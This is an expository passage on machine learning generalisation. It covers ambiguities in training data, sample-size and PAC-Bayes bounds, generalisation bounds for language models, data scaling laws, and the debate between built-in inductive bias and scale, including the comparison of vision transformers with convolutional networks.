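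In image recognition datasets, birds usually appear against natural backgrounds, so a classifier can often label them correctly from either their shape or the background. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to do the task as desired. They argue that larger datasets and models do not close this gap, and that closing it often requires knowledge of the task. That is right if the extra data come from the same source, but larger datasets often draw on more sources. These may include photographs of pigeons in city streets, which a classifier relying on the background would tend to mislabel.

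The rarer examples of this sort are, the closer kind 2 comes to kind 1. Young shows that if a fraction η of the examples are informative, a learner needs on the order of 1/η examples before the informative ones help much. If one photograph in a million separates two rules, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such photograph, while for a sample of five million the chance is below 1%. In the smaller sample, the two rules will therefore usually agree on every example.

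### Early case counts in an epidemic

An epidemic model with only two unknown numbers can have the same ambiguity. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use a standard model that divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infectious and R who have recovered. The number of infectious people changes at the rate

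dI/dt = βI·(S/N) − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days that a patient stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I. Case counts then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. They provide one equation for two unknowns.

Take β = 0.4 and D = 5 in one epidemic, and β = 0.3 and D = 10 in another. Both grow at 0.2 a day, so cases double about every three and a half days. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD), and the model's equations give the share of the population infected at that moment as

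1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

With βD = 2 in the first epidemic and βD = 3 in the second, the peaks are about 15% and 30%, so a health service would need roughly twice as many beds for the second.

| Share of people who can still catch the disease | Daily growth rate with β = 0.4, D = 5 | Daily growth rate with β = 0.3, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 99% | 0.196 | 0.197 |
| 90% | 0.160 | 0.170 |
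| 50% | 0 (the peak) | 0.050 |

More early counts cannrealistically separate the two epidemics, because their growth rates differ by only 0.001 even after 1% of the population has caught the disease. Later counts can, but the difference becomes obvious only around the peak that the forecast was meant to predict. Measuring how long patients stay infectious distinguishes the two immediately. If they stay infectious for ten days, then β = 0.2 + 1/10 = 0.3.

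D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the hypothesis space contained the correct function. They fitted β and D to the early infections by gradient descent, and the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Two of the fits matched the early data identically but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists who advise governments deal with this by using outside data on how the infection progresses in patients and how often people meet.

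### Kind 3: a label that is not the thing wanted

Suppose now that the café bakes 40 croissants every morning and on busy days sells the last one by ten o'clock. The owner wants to know demand, but the till records sales, which are 40 on a day when 55 people wanted a croissant. A network trained on these records learns to predict sales, and if the owner bakes what it predicts, she will keep running out. More till records only make the network better at predicting the wrong quantity. An ordinary test set won't reveal the problem, because its labels are sales too.

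To find out how demand differs from sales, the owner could bake 80 croissants a day for a few weeks, or ask the staff to count the customers who leave without one.

Even without such information, the records may allow some conclusions about demand. Manski stresses that identification can be partial, and that the median is easier to determine than the mean when records cut off the high values. If the café sells out on fewer than half its days, median sales equal median demand, because the median does not depend on how far demand exceeded 40 on the busiest days. Average demand does depend on this, so average sales give only a lower limit for it. These conclusions require knowing exactly how sales differ from demand. A bank that trains on its officers' past decisions because it lacks repayment records usually knows much less about how those decisions differ from repayment.

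### Kind 4: an outcome that the inputs do not determine

On two dry Tuesdays the café sells 31 and 38 croissants. The inputs are identical, so no function of them can predict both numbers correctly. This variation accounts for the constant 36 in the formula for the expected squared error, which remains however many Tuesdays the program has seen. More records give a better estimate of how much sales vary, which helps the owner decide how many spare croissants to bake, but they don't show which Tuesdays will be busy.

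Adding another input might reduce the error. If the number of guests at the hotel next door accounts for 27 of the 36, adding it leaves 9, and the typical error falls from about 6 croissants to about 3, once there are enough records to learn from. Statisticians use the term aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, for the variation that remains when the inputs are known. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, also distinguishes collecting more examples, which does not reduce this uncertainty, from measuring more features, which can.

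Whether an outcome counts as chance therefore depends on the inputs. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin, the usual example of pure chance, could predict the result better than by guessing. But some outcomes, such as radioactive decay, are random by physical law, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), so no richer model would remove the uncertainty.

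Adding an input can also leave fewer examples of each case. If the café's program now distinguishes days when the hotel is full from days when it is not, 20 dry Tuesdays may split into two groups of ten. The new input reduces an ambiguity of kind 4 but increases one of kind 1, which the owner can then reduce by collecting more records.

### Label noise, distribution shift and borderline cases

Label noise means mistakes in the recorded labels, such as a cashier typing 43 instead of 34. To a learner, random mistakes look like an outcome that the inputs do not determine, and *JUCAL* counts both as aleatoric. Checking the receipts corrects the typing errors, but sales on two dry Tuesdays can still differ. Mistakes tend to cancel out in the average over many days if they are too high as often as too low, but not if they all go in one direction, for example because some sales never reach the till.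 In that case, the label no longer measures what we want to predict.

Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data in use, whereas all four ambiguities are already present in the training data. The two often occur together. When the pianist moves to Thursdays, the shift exposes an ambiguity that had been harmless. But if a large office opens next door and demand doubles, a correct rule becomes out of date, even if the old records had fully determined it. D'Amour and colleagues make a related distinction. If the training data favour a rule that fails in use, one would expect identically trained models to fail in the same way. But such models can behave quite differently when the data leave the rule open, as the team found when they retrained several deep networks.

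Developers often train several networks and use their disagreement to measure how much the data leave undetermined. Young proves that this measure can fail. In one idealised setting, all the networks converge on the same predictions even though the task remains ambiguous. In another, how much they disagree depends on the spread of the random starting weights. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the rule.

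Kinds 2 and 3 also overlap. If the café has never sold out, sales equal demand on every day in the records, so the sales figures are correct labels for demand. A rule for sales and a rule for demand then agree on everything the source produces, and their predictions differ only when the owner starts baking less.

A single task can have all four ambiguities, but a model's error on an ordinary test set reflects only some of them. In the café example, the error reflects the day-to-day variation and the shortage of records. It does not reflect the ambiguities involving the pianist or the customers who found the shelf empty, because the test days come from the same Fridays and the same till.

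## How examples rule out candidate functions

Collecting more days of the same kind removes only one of the ambiguities in the café owner's records, the one caused by having too few examples. The number of examples needed depends on how many functions the learner could have chosen, or on how strongly it favoured some of them from the start.

### Counting the rules that survive

Suppose the bank draws n past applicants at random and keeps every rule in its hypothesis space H that gives the right answer for all of them. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of applicants. A bad rule is right about one random applicant with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives all n with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most

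|H|·(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ |H|·e^(−εn).

To keep this below a chosen risk δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving rule then has an error of at most ε. Wilson cites a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant for guarantees of this kind.

Suppose the bank records 20 yes/no facts about each applicant, which makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible applicants. The bank wants an error of at most 10% (ε = 0.1) and accepts a 5% risk of an unlucky sample (δ = 0.05). The smallest hypothesis space in the table below consists of conjunctions, such as "accept anyone who has a job and has never defaulted". For each fact, a conjunction requires a yes, requires a no, or ignores it, so there are 3^20 conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. Linear threshold rules give points for each fact and accept applicants whose total is high enough.

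| Hypothesis space | Number of rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 3^20 | about 250 |
| Linear threshold rules | at most 2^400 | about 2,800 |
| All functions | 2^1,048,576 | about 7.3 million |

A rule with an error of 10% has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of fitting all of 100 applicants. But with 3.5 billion conjunctions, up to 90,000 or so bad ones could remain on average. After 250 applicants, that average falls to about 0.01. The formula depends only on the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling that number adds just seven examples, and a few thousand examples are enough to find a good rule among 2^400.

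For the space of all functions, even the logarithm is huge, and the formula gives about seven times as many examples as there are possible applicants, which is more than necessary. If all applicants are equally likely, about 2.4 million random draws are enough, but only because the bank would then have seen about 90% of the possible applicants, and a surviving rule can be wrong only about the rest.

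The guarantee also does not ensure that any rule will survive. If the labels of 250 applicants came from coin tosses, the chance that some conjunction fits them all would be less than 1 in 10^65. A fit is therefore strong evidence, but if a bank's good customers do not follow a conjunction, the bank will probably not find one that fits.

Counting candidate functions cannot explain why deep networks generalise. The smallest of the image classifiers that fitted random labels had about 1.2 million parameters. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be about 2^1,200,000 settings, and an error of 10% would require 8.3 million images by the formula, far more than the 50,000 in the training set.

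### Replacing the count with a preference

Wilson recommends a bound that uses preferences instead of counts. Before seeing the data, give every function h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

error on new examples ≤ error on the training examples + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

For a single function chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows that the training error falls below the true error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). The counting argument in effect gives every function an equal share of the risk δ, whereas here each function h gets the share δ·P(h). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the square root in the bound. The shares add up to at most δ, so the probability that the bound fails for at least one function is also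 at most δ.

With equal weights P(h) = 1/|H|, this is again a counting bound, now for rules that make some mistakes on the training data. Because mistakes are allowed, keeping the gap between training error and true error below 0.1 takes about 1,250 examples for conjunctions, instead of 250.

It is more useful to base the weights on description length, so that a function that takes k bits to describe gets the weight 2^(−k) and ln 1/P(h) is about 0.69k. The gap then depends on the description length of the function that training returns instead of the size of the hypothesis space. With δ = 0.05 and 100,000 examples, a 1,000-bit function has a gap of about 0.06. A 100,000-bit function has a gap of 0.59, which is useless for yes/no answers because a coin toss has an error of 0.5. Reducing that gap to 0.06 takes about 10 million examples.

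The weights do not have to describe the world or match the preferences of the training procedure. If they suit the problem badly, the bound still holds, but the gap is too large to be useful. Any description of a network gives a valid bound, even if it is not the shortest, so researchers train a network, compress it and use the size of the file. Wilson reports that this approach bounded the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with 95% confidence. Under the simple formula above, a network with no training errors would have to compress to about 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte, to get a bound that low.

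The bound also correctly gives no guarantee when the labels are random. A file that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes usually has to contain about 166,000 bits, because random labels usually can't be compressed. At that size, the bound only limits the gap to a value greater than 1, which the gap could never exceed anyway.

A test set gives a much better guarantee for measuring how good a finished network is. The network is then a single function chosen without using the test examples, so P(h) = 1, and with 10,000 test examples the gap is about 0.012. Bounds based on training data are of interest because they might explain why the test result is good. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it unclear, after much research with mixed results, whether such explanations apply to practical networks.

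### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss on a token, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that such models are harder to bound than image classifiers because the tokens of a text are not independent, the loss has no upper limit, and the models have far more parameters. The paper still obtained the first bounds for language models that were lower than the loss from giving every token equal probability.

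Those bounds treated whole documents as the independent examples. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that they worked only for versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. The paper instead counts every token as an example, using a theorem about sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. With a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, this gave useful bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, once each weight was rounded to between two and four bits.

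The larger number of examples comes with a narrower guarantee, which covers newly drawn next tokens after contexts from the training data, but not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts. They also report that, across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity had a correlation of 97.9% with average accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support, since almost anything that improves with size would correlate well. Their finding that a model lost memorised facts sooner than regular patterns as they compressed it further fits the theory better, because it suggests that compression preserves the part of the model that generalises.

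Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, calculate the guarantee for a typical case. They assume 50,000 possible tokens, three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The model's description then takes up about 0.1 nats per training token, and their bound allows the expected loss to exceed the training loss by about 1.8 nats. Since the training loss is around 2 nats, the bound guarantees an expected loss of at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly. Losses of 2, 3.8 and 10.8 nats correspond to typical probabilities of about 14%, 2% and 0.002% for the right token.

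This rules out pure memorisation, but the true gap is far smaller than 1.8 nats when a model sees its data only once or a few times. The bound gets tighter for larger models trained at the same ratio, because their loss varies less from token to token and rounding their weights harms their performance less.

### A proof that architecture can save examples

All these results show how many examples are enough. Showing that a learner needs many examples requires a proof that it fails with fewer. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) gives such a proof for fully connected networks, on a task that convolutional networks can learn from very few examples.

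A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything that a convolutional one can, so any difference in how well they perform has to come from training. If the fully connected network's starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, and it is trained with ordinary gradient descent, then applying the same rotation to all training and test inputs doesn't change how well it performs.

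A small example shows why indifference to rotation is a handicap. Each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. A person would see the rule after a few examples. But if the non-zero number is in a position not seen in training, the input is at right angles to every training input whether the number is 1 or −1, so a learner that is indifferent to rotation cannot tell the two cases apart. With fewer than d/2 examples, it is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

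In the main result, each input consists of 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on whether the squares of the first d add up to more than the squares of the last d. A fully connected network of any depth and width, trained in the way just described, needs on the order of d² examples to get its error below a fixed level, while the number a two-layer convolutional network needs does not depend on d.

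The proof counts functions, much as the bank's formula does. A rotationally invariant learner has to learn every rotated version of the task equally well. Rotations in d dimensions have d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, so the number of clearly different versions grows exponentially with d². Each label supplies at most one bit of information, so identifying the right version takes on the order of d² labels.

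The result also covers gradient descent with momentum and with a penalty on squared weights. It does not cover Adam, a popular optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight, because rotating the inputs affects Adam. Reordering the inputs does not, and Li and colleagues prove a smaller difference for learners with only this weaker symmetry. In their task, the learner must tell whether two white pixels in a black row of d pixels are next to each other or have one pixel between them. A learner with only the weaker symmetry needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its error to a quarter, whereas seven examples are enough to give a convolutional network a 95% chance of learning a perfect rule, however long the row is.

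Both tasks are artificial and suit convolution unusually well. Li and colleagues also trained networks on real CIFAR-10 photographs, and the convolutional ones consistently did better, but the labels were still artificial, since they recorded which of two colour channels was stronger. The proof shows that a suitable architecture can save a very large number of examples, but not how many it saves on an ordinary task such as recognising horses.

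### Scaling laws for data

Since no bound predicts how quickly a real network improves, researchers measure it by training models on datasets of increasing size. For a model of a given size, the test loss usually follows a power law,

L(D) = E + B/D^a,

where D is the number of training tokens. The floor E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, partly because the text before a word does not determine the word. The exponent a determines how fast the rest shrinks. A study by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, combined this with a similar term A/N^α for the number of parameters N.

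Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the Chinchilla data and obtained E = 1.82, B = 2,144 and a = 0.37. For a model so large that its size no longer affects the loss, the predicted loss is 2.88 nats at a billion training tokens, 2.27 at ten billion, 2.01 at a hundred billion and 1.90 at a trillion. Each tenfold increase in data divides the excess over the floor, E, by about 2.3.

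The fitted exponents are less certain than they look. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the floor, as some earlier studies did, can more than halve an exponent. When they fitted each model size in the Chinchilla data separately, the fit was much better and the exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) also object to adding separate terms for data and model size. The sum predicts the loss poorly when data are very scarce or very plentiful for the size of the model, and an extra exponent linking the two terms reduces the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

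#### Explanations based on the data

The usual explanation is that the data follow power laws. Suppose predicting text requires many separate skills, the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5), and a model learns a skill after seeing it a fixed number of times. With eight times the data, the model learns four times as many skills. The total frequency of the skills it has not learned falls by half, so the loss follows a power law with a = 1/3. The exponent depends on how quickly the frequencies fall with k.

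Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from two measurable properties of text. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√D, so the model can use context only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). Putting the usable distance in place of n gives

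a = γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give a prediction of a = 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the prediction was a = 0.141. Small language models trained from scratch on these texts improved at about the predicted rates.

The result is impressive because nobody adjusted the formula to fit the learning curves. However, the team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, since counting long contexts directly is not feasible. Different architectures did give similar values. The useful context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

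#### Explanations based on training

A scaling law can arise without power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on random walks through a random graph of about 8,000 points and 50,000 connections. Neither the connections nor the walks follow a power law, but the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. Counting how often each point follows another would give an exponent of 1. On ordinary text, a two-layer transformer had an exponent of about 0.5.

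Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, trace the exponent to the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. When one token is much more likely than the others, the scores have to move far apart, and as they do, the slopes that drive training shrink. According to this theory, the excess loss falls with training time t as t^(−1/3), whatever the details of the data. A large language model usually sees each text about once, so the number of tokens grows with training time and the loss falls with the amount of data at the same exponent. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the exponent of 1/3 in toy models whenever one softmax layer produces sharply peaked probabilities.

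Liu and Gore note that two exponents fitted to the Chinchilla results, 0.28 in the original study and 0.37 in a replication, are both close to 1/3. This is only modest support for the theory, given how much the exponents vary between model sizes. The random walks do not refute the theory, since each point has about 13 equally likely successors, so the probabilities are not sharply peaked. The exponent of 0.5 on ordinary text is harder to reconcile with the theory, unless such small models have not yet reached the regime it describes.

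The proposed exponents differ a great deal in practice. To halve the excess loss, one has to multiply the data by 2^(1/a).

| Exponent a | Source of the exponent | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Two-layer transformers on text | 4 times as much |
| 0.37 | Refitted Chinchilla data | 6.6 times |
| 1/3 | Softmax theory | 8 times |
| 0.28 | Original Chinchilla fit | 12 times |
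| 0.185 | Prediction for TinyStories | 42 times |
| 0.141 | Prediction for Wikipedia articles | 136 times |

Part of the disagreement may come from the fits. Cagnetta and colleagues rescale the loss curves without subtracting a floor, which tends to lower the exponent. The two theories may also answer different questions, because Cagnetta and colleagues study models limited by the amount of distinct text, whereas Liu and Gore think that large models are limited by the number of training steps and could keep improving on text they have already seen. Training large models repeatedly on a fixed text would help decide between these views. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that an exponent may not be a property of the data at all, because it can change with how a network learns and how researchers prepare the data. For now, a developer who needs the exponent for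 a new dataset has to measure it.

### The assumption of a common source

The sample-size formula, the bounds and the proof about convolutional networks assume that future inputs come from the same source as the training data. Scaling laws depend on this assumption too, because researchers measure the loss on held-out text from that source.

Suppose the bank has a rule whose error is guaranteed to be at most 10%, and 8% of its applicants are self-employed. The rule could be wrong about every one of them and still meet the guarantee. If the bank opens a branch where 80% of the applicants are self-employed, the error there could be 80% or more. Ten times as many examples from the old branches would lower the guaranteed maximum to 1%, so the rule would have to be right about most of the self-employed applicants at those branches. But if the old branches never had a self-employed applicant, no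 number of examples from them would limit the error at the new one.

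## Replacing built-in structure with data

The bank needs far fewer examples to find a good rule among conjunctions than among all functions. Building knowledge into a model therefore saves data if the knowledge is right, but a developer with enough data may be able to leave it out. Researchers have long disagreed about which approach is better for hard tasks such as vision.

### The argument for building structure in

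Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, argued that flexible networks could not learn difficult perceptual tasks from examples alone. They start by splitting a learner's expected squared error in two. Let f(x) be the learner's output after training on a random sample, m(x) the average of f(x) over all such samples, and g(x) the best possible prediction. Then

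E[(f(x) − g(x))²] = (m(x) − g(x))² + E[(f(x) − m(x))²].

The first term is the square of the statistical bias and the second is the variance. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A learner with few built-in assumptions has a small statistical bias but a large variance.
2. Both terms can shrink to zero with unlimited examples, but with a fixed number of examples, reducing one usually increases the other.
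3. An image consists of so many numbers that no realistic training set covers the possibilities, so the learner has to extrapolate.
4. A general-purpose learner extrapolates by continuity or by some kind of parsimony, which is usually not enough for a hard perceptual task.
5. Designers therefore have to build in the important generalisations themselves.

Geman and colleagues give the example of a machine that reads every legible handwritten character, whatever the pen, surface or lighting. Theory guarantees that a flexible learner would make no errors on this task with enough examples, but they thought that a large enough training set "exists only in theory". Faster hardware would not help, because it would not supply the missing examples.

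Geman and colleagues did not apply this argument to every task. They thought a flexible method made sense for predicting loan defaults, because lenders had records of many thousands of loans, with only about 20 facts on each applicant, and nobody had a well-founded theory of who defaults. They also pointed out that a built-in assumption does no harm if the hypothesis space still contains a good approximation to the right function.

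### The argument for leaving it out

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew the opposite moral from the history of AI:

1. The price of computation falls exponentially, so much more of it becomes available soon after a typical research project ends.
2. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems, and this helps in the short term.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can hinder progress, partly because it complicates a method and makes it harder to use more computation.
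4. The breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, which keep improving as computation grows.
5. Researchers should therefore build in general methods for discovering structure, and leave out the structure they have discovered themselves.

Sutton cites four cases as evidence. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features.

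The vision case supports Sutton less clearly than the others. He writes that modern networks use only convolution and certain invariances, but these are built-in assumptions about space and symmetry, and he lists both among what researchers should not build in. Ebtekar and colleagues note that convolutional networks have since largely given way to methods with even weaker built-in structure, which fits his prediction. Still, Sutton chose the four cases to make his point, so they are limited evidence about new problems.

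The two arguments also concern different resources, since Geman and colleagues take the number of examples as fixed, while Sutton relies on the growth of computation. In Go, computation can produce examples because a program can play against itself, but cheaper processors do not by themselves produce more labelled photographs. Both arguments could be right, and which one applies to vision depends on how much data developers can get.

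### What convolution assumes and what a vision transformer drops

A fully connected layer that turns a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels into another 32 by 32 grid of numbers has a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions, or 1,048,576 in total. Convolution adds two assumptions. The first is locality, which means that each output depends only on a small patch of the input. If the patch is 3 by 3 pixels, this leaves 9,216 weights, ignoring the edges of the image. The second is weight sharing, which means that the layer uses the same weights at every position. This reduces the total to nine.

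Because of weight sharing, moving an object three pixels to the right moves a convolutional layer's response to it three pixels to the right. This property is called translation equivariance and is written f(Tx) = T f(x), where T is the shift. The final label should instead be invariant, f(Tx) = f(x), since a cat is still a cat when it moves. Locality and weight sharing are hard biases because no setting of the filter's nine weights can break them.

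Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which drops most of this structure. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. To each list it adds another learned list that stands for the patch's position. In an attention layer, the network scores how relevant each patch j is to each patch i, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and computes

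outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where vⱼ is a linear function of patch j. Even in the first layer, a patch in one corner can draw on a patch in the opposite corner.

The design still assumes that the pixels within a patch belong together, and it processes every patch with the same weights. But it starts with no information about which patches are neighbours, just as a fully connected network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours.

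The network learns the layout of the image patches from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. Some attention heads in the lowest layers drew mainly on nearby patches, much as a convolution does, while others drew on most of the image. Explicitly encoding each patch's row and column did not help. In a test with five labelled images per class, accuracy was 64.0% with this encoding, 64.2% when the network learned the layout itself, and 61.4% when it had no position information.

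### Three sizes of pretraining set

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on three image collections, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and measured their accuracy there. The largest collection, JFT-300M, is internal to Google.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet (1.3 million images) | ImageNet-21k (14 million) | JFT-300M (303 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 77.91% | 83.97% | 84.15% |
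| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 76.53% | 85.15% | 87.12% |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | not reported | 85.13% | 88.04% |

On the smallest dataset, the 307-million-parameter transformer did worse than the 86-million-parameter one, even though the team had tuned the settings that limit overfitting. ResNets, a standard type of convolutional network, beat the transformers on that dataset, but the transformers overtook them on the larger ones.

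The three collections also differ in their categories and sources, so the team repeated the comparison on random subsets of JFT-300M with the same training settings. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when both trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. This is cleaner evidence that convolution's advantage depends on the amount of data. The paper concludes that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

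The result contradicts Geman and colleagues' conclusion but not their point about coverage. Even 303 million images are far too few to cover the possibilities, so a classifier still has to extrapolate to almost every new photograph. The weak step in their argument was the assumption that a general-purpose learner would extrapolate badly. They saw no reason to expect networks to do much better than other flexible methods, but the soft biases of deep networks may be one.

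### Comparisons at equal compute

The transformers also seemed to use computation more efficiently. Averaged over five datasets, they matched the performance of ResNets with a quarter to half of the computation. For example, one transformer reached 87.12% accuracy on ImageNet after 1,567 exaFLOPs of pretraining (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), while the largest ResNet needed 3,306 exaFLOPs to reach 87.22%.

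Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built hybrids, in which a convolutional network processes the image before a transformer does. A small hybrid reached 84.90% with 106 exaFLOPs, while a pure transformer reached 84.15% with 224. Among the largest models in this comparison, a hybrid and a pure transformer both scored 87.12% with about 1,600 exaFLOPs. Convolution therefore helped the smaller models but gave no clear advantage at this size.

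But ResNets were no longer the best convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices that others had tried separately into a purely convolutional network that competed well with leading transformers on several vision tasks. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then trained NFNets, a convolutional design as old as the first vision transformers, on about 4 billion labelled images. They compared their results with those published for transformers, estimating how long the transformers would have taken to pretrain on the same type of chip.

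| Network | Type | Pretraining time (TPU-v4 core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the fine-tuning raised the NFNet's score to 90.4%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the transformers had trained on an earlier version of the image collection and the NFNets were optimised for this chip. Even so, the earlier gap is hard to attribute to convolution itself, because a better convolutional network closed it.

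Smith and colleagues say that their result reinforces the bitter lesson, because data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The result supports Sutton's advice to rely on scale, but not his claim that built-in knowledge eventually limits a system's performance, since the convolutional network had not fallen behind even with 4 billion images. Built-in assumptions that are nearly right may become unnecessary without ever hurting performance.

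### Symmetries that networks learn

Wilson cites a surprising finding, that trained transformers can be more translation-equivariant than convolutional networks. It comes from Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, who measured how much the outputs of 410 trained image classifiers changed when the image moved very slightly. If T now stands for a shift by a tiny distance t, their measure is the average of

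‖f(Tx) − f(x)‖² / t²

over many images, divided by the number of outputs. A perfectly invariant classifier scores zero.

More accurate classifiers had lower scores, whatever their architecture. Many transformers scored better than many convolutional networks, but the two types did not differ significantly at equal accuracy. The finding Wilson cites is therefore correct, but it does not mean that attention produces this symmetry better than convolution does.

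Convolutional networks are not perfectly equivariant because of an effect called aliasing. Suppose a row of eight pixels records a striped pattern with seven light-dark cycles. The pixels are too coarse to capture so many stripes, so they record the same values as they would for a pattern with a single cycle. If the fine stripes move a seventh of a pixel to the right, the recorded values change as if the single cycle had moved a whole pixel to the left. Layers that reduce the resolution cause aliasing, as do activation functions such as the ReLU, which create detail too fine for the grid to represent. Transformers contain similar components.

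Researchers had designed a filter that reduces aliasing in convolutional networks. It helped, but Gruver and colleagues found that larger models, more data and better training methods reduced the error more. Some of those methods, such as blending two training images into one, have no obvious connection to shifts.

A symmetry that a network has learned may not hold on unfamiliar images. All types of model were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger on medical images, which differed greatly from the training data. Convolutional networks had no advantage here, because their built-in symmetry guarantees nothing about new kinds of image once aliasing has broken it.

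Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on handwritten digits turned to random angles. The transformer had to learn rotation symmetry from data, yet its error of 1.14% was lower than that of several networks with the symmetry built in. The best network with built-in symmetry had an error of 0.68%, about 40% lower.

### A rotating molecule

The symmetry is exact in physics, where turning an isolated molecule changes nothing about its energy. A neural force field is a network that takes the positions x of a molecule's atoms and predicts its energy E and the force F on each atom. For every rotation R, the correct functions satisfy

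E(Rx) = E(x) and F(Rx) = R F(x).

Suppose two atoms lie on a horizontal line and the force on the right-hand one points right. If we rotate the molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise, that atom is at the top and the force on it must point up. A fully connected network that receives plain coordinates has to learn from examples in many orientations that the force rotates with the molecule.

One way to build in the symmetry is to give the network only the distances between atoms, which don't change when the molecule turns. The network predicts the energy E, and the force is its negative gradient, F = −∂E/∂x, which automatically turns with the molecule. For a three-atom molecule such as water, the network then takes three distances as input instead of nine coordinates.

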